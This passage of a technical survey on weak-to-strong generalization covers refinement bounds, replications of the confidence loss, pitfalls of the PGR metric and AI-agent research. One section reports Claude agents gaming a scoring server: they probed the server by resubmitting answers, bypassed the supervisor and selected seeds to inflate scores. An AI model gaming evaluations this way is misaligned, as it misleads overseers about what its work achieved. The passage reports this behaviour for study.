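With W = S = 1, the best choice is η = 1, which still leaves an error of 0.5, however many weak labels are used. The proof assumes a linear student that can fit the supervisor's errors. In that case, Charikar and colleagues' bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

For refinement, the bound on the error is, up to a constant factor,

dσ²/n + R exp(−mρ).

Here d is the number of input features, σ² is the noise in the answers, and n is the number of refined labels. R is the total weight the strong model initially gives the wrong concepts divided by the weight it gives the right one, and m is the number of weak examples in the prompt. A weaker supervisor has a smaller ρ. Suppose the strong model initially gives the right concept a weight of 10%, so R = 9. With ρ = 1, five examples reduce the second term to about 0.06. With a weaker supervisor, where ρ = 0.5, five examples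 leave it at 0.74, and it takes ten to reach 0.06.

In this model, a weak supervisor therefore slows refinement but doesn't limit how low the error can go. This result holds only if the strong model can already produce the right concept. Refinement can bring out a pirate style or a reasoning ability that the model learned in pretraining, but it can't add one that the model lacks.

The mathematics experiments fit this account fairly well. On GSM8K and MATH, finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on the answers of three smaller models never improved it and often made it substantially worse, while finetuning it on refined answers improved it. With GPT-4o mini, finetuning on refined answers again did better than direct finetuning, but it improved the model only slightly.

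Refinement can also go wrong when the strong model infers the wrong lesson from the examples. In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote short biographies of famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs and then inserted factual errors. The aim was to teach a student to write about women more often without learning the errors. When the strong model tried to infer the intended values from these biographies, it inferred harmful ones, apparently because the biographies misrepresented the women's achievements. Somerstep and colleagues therefore had the strong model correct each biography separately, without inferring a general pattern. GPT-4o mini scored 8.76 out of 10 for accuracy before training, 6.81 after finetuning on the flawed biographies, and 8.77 after finetuning on the corrected ones. The share of its stories about women rose from 92% to 98% with the corrected versions.

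A later paper by Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, is less optimistic about refinement. It considers a strong model that lacks information about how the weak labels are biased and may therefore infer the wrong concept from the examples. If it does so 10% of the time, about 10% of the refined labels will come from the wrong concept, and enlarging the training set won't reduce that share. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, neither training on weak labels nor refining them converges to the target. They describe an idealised procedure that does converge, though it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. On GSM8K, their student trained on refined labels scored below one trained on high-quality answers from a capable model.

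## Do the gains hold up across tasks, model families and sizes?

Each method has helped on at least one task, but none has helped on all of them. The table sorts the results by task and lists the student models' families. "Untested" means that none of the studies the table draws on tried that combination.

| Method | Language questions | Chess | Mathematics | Chat preferences | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
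| Confidence loss | GPT-4 family: gain. Llama, Qwen: mixed | GPT-4 family: no gain | Untested | GPT-2: slight gain | Burns and colleagues: median PGR up from 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Early stopping on weak labels | GPT-4 family: small gain | Untested | Untested | Untested | Burns and colleagues: about 5 points of PGR |
| Confidence filter | GPT-4 family: gain only with poor labels. Qwen, OLMo2: little gain | GPT-4 family: gain only with poor labels. OLMo2, Qwen3: mostly gain | Llama, DeepSeek: gain. Qwen3: mixed | Qwen3: unclear | Shi and colleagues: about 5 points of accuracy on GSM8K with Llama |
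| Trained filter | OLMo2, Qwen3: gain | OLMo2, Qwen3: gain | Qwen3, Llama: gain | Untested | *Trust Functions*: 51.1% on MATH, against 43.0% with random selection |
| Chain of models | GPT-4 family: small gain. Llama, Qwen: mostly no gain | GPT-4 family, Qwen3: gain | Untested | GPT-4 family: no gain | Burns and colleagues: chess accuracy kept rising as the gap widened |

The entry for the confidence loss on chess relies on EleutherAI, which reported in its summary of the 2023 results that the loss did not help. Results are weakest on chat preferences, where the only clear gain is a slight one that Yao and colleagues found with GPT-2 students. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

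Most entries in the table rest on one or two studies. More groups have repeated the confidence loss experiments on language questions than any others, so they are the best test of whether a large gain carries over to other models.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI had a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. It used the 2023 language datasets, with separate versions of SciQ with and without the supporting passage, and added two more datasets. Of the resulting 25, 21 had a gap to recover. EleutherAI trained the students for up to three passes with low-rank updates and kept the checkpoint that best matched held-out weak labels.

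With half the weight on the student's own predictions, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI's reported significance tests give only weak support for a gain. A paired t-test, which compares the average gain with how much the gains vary, gave p = .135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the rank of each difference instead of its size, gave p = .079.

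A simple sign test, which ignores the sizes, would have given a much smaller p-value of about .013. That is the probability of getting at least 16 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin, which happens in 27,896 of the 2,097,152 possible sequences.

The tests disagree because the confidence loss tended to hurt performance by more than it helped. If the improvements and harms were equally large, then with the 21 differences ranked from smallest (1) to largest (21), the five datasets where it did worse would have an average rank of 11. The p-value of .079 implies an average rank of about 15 for those five, compared with about 10 for the sixteen where it did better. So the confidence loss seems to have helped a little on most datasets and done more damage on a few. A developer who can't tell in advance which datasets it will help would gain little from it on average.

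Even the p-value of .013 is somewhat too low. EleutherAI tried three modified losses, and multiplying by three to correct for this gives about .04. The datasets are also not fully independent, since two are versions of SciQ.

EleutherAI pointed out that its models may be too small to show the effect. To place them on OpenAI's scale, it assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B has 1/250 as many parameters as GPT-4 and used about 1/60,000 of the compute. OpenAI's confidence loss had little effect in that range. The replication therefore agrees with the 2023 paper in the range they both cover, but it can't confirm the paper's main result, which came from much larger students. The placement is rough because a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text would belong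 higher on the scale.

Neither of the other two losses, the entropy penalty and a "confidence window", was convincingly better than cross-entropy. The confidence window trained the student only on questions it was still unsure about. Once the student's probability moved far enough from 0.5, the question dropped out of training, so its label had no further effect, whether or not it agreed with the student.

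EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training set, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. If the student is already better than its supervisor, the copy should do no worse than the student if it imitates it perfectly, and might do better if the imitation is imperfect. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI noted that many rounds might lead to whatever rule is most natural to the model, even if it is unrelated to the task.

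The last group of experiments used probes, small predictors trained to predict the weak labels from the pretrained Llama model's middle-layer activations. One probe was a logistic regression. The other averaged the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. EleutherAI hoped these simple predictors would follow distinctions the large model already made without picking up the supervisor's quirks. It tried using the probes' answers directly, training the student on them, and dropping the 10% of examples where a probe disagreed most with the weak label. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although they occasionally beat it on individual datasets.

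EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks, which would explain why so many different changes failed. But EleutherAI's ordinary training included the confidence term and early stopping, so the relabelling and probe experiments were compared with a student that already used two of the countermeasures.

### The same loss with other models

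The accuracies given earlier from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* show when the confidence loss helped the paper's Qwen student. The table sorts them by how many percentage points the naively finetuned student was ahead of its supervisor.

| Supervisor and task | Naive student's lead over supervisor | Change from confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 13.2 | +4.3 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 4.8 | +1.4 |
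| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 4.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 1.9 | +1.7 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 1.0 | −3.7 |

The loss helped most where the student was already well ahead of its supervisor, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on disagreements. There are only six results, but noise in the naive score can't have produced this pattern, because a naive score that was too high by chance would increase the student's lead and reduce the apparent gain from the loss.

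The last row also shows why the gap to the ceiling is a poor predictor of whether the confidence loss will help. On BoolQ, GPT-2 was 25 points below the ceiling, and OpenAI's loss had done best with wide gaps like this. But the student had closed only one point of the gap, so it had few correct answers of its own for the loss to preserve. The confidence loss, the product loss and the adaptive weight all took the student below GPT-2's own accuracy. With the stronger Qwen supervisor, all three beat naive finetuning on the same task.

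Reverse KL, which reduces a label's influence when the student confidently disagrees with it, was steadier, beating naive finetuning in all six cases by 0.4 to 2.1 points. This adds a third model family to the two tested by Yao and colleagues, who found that reverse KL helped consistently with GPT-2 but not with Pythia.

Jeon and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. Some students classified Amazon reviews written by people absent from the supervisor's training data. Others, from the Meditron family of medical models, learned to answer American medical exam questions from the labels of a supervisor trained on Indian exam questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

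| Student and task | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence, fixed weight | Confidence, adaptive weight | Chain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, reviews | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 7B, reviews | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 14B, reviews | 66.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Meditron 7B, medicine | 25.7 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 25.7 | 25.8 | 27.6 |
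| Meditron 70B, medicine | 25.7 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 36.4 |

With the two tests on familiar reviewers described earlier, this makes seven text settings. The fixed confidence loss beat naive finetuning in one of them, the chain also beat it in one, and the adaptive weight beat it in none. Most of the differences are under half a point, which suggests that none of the three methods helped.

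The confidence loss made no difference even when the student had 70 billion parameters, 140 times as many as its supervisor. But this result doesn't test OpenAI's claim about large students well. The supervisor was right on 25.7% of questions, about the rate of guessing among four options, so its labels carried almost no information. Jeon and colleagues also trained only a linear classifier on top of the frozen student in their own method, and probably in the methods they compared it with, whereas OpenAI got its gain by finetuning the whole model.

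The chain did better on images, where it beat naive finetuning on all three sets of unfamiliar photographs, by 1.7 points on average. It scored 1.1 points below naive finetuning on ImageNet, where the supervisor and student saw the same kind of picture.

Size may also have a different effect when the student learns to write replies. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that its method improved a model's alignment more when the supervisor and student were close in size. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Gains were also larger when a 3-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 3-billion-parameter one, although the size ratio is about the same. So the student's size seems to matter as well as the gap.

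### Methods found by AI agents

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find better methods, each starting from a different, deliberately vague research direction. They ran their own experiments, shared findings and code, and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The supervisor was a Qwen1.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion.

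The human comparison was the week of hand-tuning described earlier, which reached a PGR of 0.23. Wen and colleagues list the four methods in the technical report: training on all weak labels, training only on confident ones, drawing answers out of the student without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The four methods didn't include the confidence loss or a chain of models, so the low human score doesn't show how well either works.

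Anthropic then applied the agents' two best methods to judging mathematics solutions and code. The better one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its heavy use of the student's predictions from before training, which were much poorer on that task.

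The technical report doesn't identify the method that scored 0.97, but it describes five others. Several closely resemble the methods in the table.

The highest-scoring of the five, with a PGR of 0.93, combines a soft filter with a reward for confidence. It looks in the student's activations for a direction that separates true answers from false ones, and trains more often on examples where this direction agrees with the weak label. It then adjusts the student so that its answers are confident and also stay the same when the two replies swap places. If p is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and q the same probability after the swap, the reward is

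(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|.

A student with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 prefers the same reply in both orders and gets 0.8. A student that favours whichever reply comes first, with p = q = 0.9, gets only 0.16. The 2023 confidence loss doesn't compare the two orders, so it would have reinforced both students equally. The swap catches only errors that depend on the order, so a student that always prefers the longer reply would still pass.

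Another method (0.78) corrects the labels with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the student's odds by the strength of the supervisor's evidence, which it estimates separately for different kinds of question. Suppose the student gives yes a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor says no. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such questions, the corrected label is 0.63, the same as the product loss's target in the earlier example. If it is right 55% of the time, the corrected label is 0.77. The product loss has to use the supervisor's stated confidence as given, while this method tries to learn how reliable that confidence is.

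Two of the others are filters. "Overlap density" (0.75) keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data. It uses the same kinds of probe that failed for EleutherAI, but it also scores each label with a probe that wasn't trained on that label, and it discards far more data. "MDL curriculum" (0.68) trains first on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on the full set at a lower learning rate. Training on the full set keeps the hard questions that an ordinary confidence filter would remove.

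The fifth method (0.62) softens the labels of examples that are hard for the student to learn. None of the five methods uses a chain of models or relies on early stopping.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but the half-point gain was not statistically significant. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model's preferences between replies, which the method started from. These were too weak to correct the labels, at least when the model had to answer with a single letter. Anthropic's announcement calls the method it tested the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was the Bayesian one, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 apparently was not tried at that scale.

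### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the results. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.

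Agents also used other tricks to exploit the scoring server. They changed their answers to the five test questions they were least sure of, one at a time, and resubmitted to learn the correct answer from whether PGR rose. They also trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues also warn that testing on a different dataset may not expose a shortcut, because some shortcuts on mathematics and code worked on the new data too.

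Unlimited submissions can inflate the scores of honest entries too. Suppose a method's measured accuracy varies by chance from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 100 seeds will then score about 2.5 points above the average, which adds 0.25 to PGR if the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set. The small drop from 0.97 on chat preferences to 0.94 on mathematics is reassuring, but they allowed retuning for the new tasks.

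In a later Anthropic project, Claude agents trained models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. A monitor had to approve each agent's code, and a separate evaluator kept the held-out data away from the agents (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). These safeguards should make the cruder tricks harder. The project still picked the best method from a leaderboard, so luck may have somewhat inflated its winning scores too.

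### Why the scores are hard to compare

All these experiments measure success against ground truth, and most also use it, directly or indirectly, to choose the method. Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while choosing their method, which makes their headline result more credible than a score picked from hundreds of attempts on one test set.

PGR also becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small, because any error in the student's accuracy is divided by that gap. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 71% and the ceiling model 72%, for a PGR of 0.5. A one-point error in the student's score would move PGR to 0 or 1. Errors in the other two scores matter as well. For example, PGR would also be 1 if the ceiling model scored 71%.

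Jeon and colleagues report an extreme case on Amazon reviews, where one method that combined several supervisors scored 63.2%, about 4.5 points below the supervisor. The ceiling was only 1.7 points above the supervisor, so the PGR was −263%. One such number can dominate an average. For example, PGRs of 40%, 50% and −263% on three datasets have a mean of −58% and a median of 40%. Burns and colleagues reported medians across their language tasks, which avoids this problem but doesn't show the datasets where a method did badly.

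Baselines also differ between papers, so a method can look better in one paper than in another simply because it was compared with a weaker baseline. On OpenAI's language tasks, "naive" training includes early stopping. *Trust Functions* uses "naive" to mean training on a random selection of weak labels, and it measures "recovery" from the untrained student's performance.

The measured gains also depend on the metric. EleutherAI computed PGR from AUC, which depends only on how the student ranks the questions. A student that drifts towards answering yes to every question loses accuracy, but its ranking can stay the same. The confidence loss's adaptive threshold is meant to prevent this drift, so an AUC-based score would miss some of the harm when the threshold fails and some of the benefit when it works.

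### Human supervisors

Even a gain that held up on every model might not hold up when the supervisors are people instead of small models. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their experiments may be easier than the real problem.

OpenAI called the first difference imitation saliency. Future models may have learned from human text to predict human errors, whereas OpenAI's students may have had no comparable representation of a small language model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes, but the trend could reverse with human labels, because a larger model may be better at predicting human errors.

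The other reason is pretraining leakage. As noted earlier, the students' pretraining data included text by people who could already do the tasks. If a future model can do something no human can, its training text won't contain examples of people doing it well. The model may still have the ability, but it may be harder to bring out with a few thousand imperfect labels.

This problem is broader than test answers appearing in the training text. Wen and colleagues made sure that memorised pretraining data would not be enough to solve their datasets, and *Trust Functions* used chess to study why its filter works, partly to avoid contamination. Those precautions guard against a student that remembers the answers, but they don't help if the student learned the skill itself from human text.

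Most supervisors in these experiments also had an advantage that people may lack, because they were trained on correct answers to the same kind of questions they later labelled. Jeon and colleagues removed this advantage by training an image classifier on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the naively finetuned student performed worse than its supervisor. This test is closer than the standard one to the situation of people overseeing a more capable model, who will often be judging work unlike anything they have seen before.

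In most of the experiments, the models also only choose between given answers, whereas an assistant has to write its own. Jeon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write replies, using the preferences of a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Naive training recovered between 22% and 41% of the gap in three tests, as judged by GPT-4o. They left out both confidence losses because the two models' outputs did not align, so the method with the largest reported gain on language questions has no result on the task most like training an assistant.
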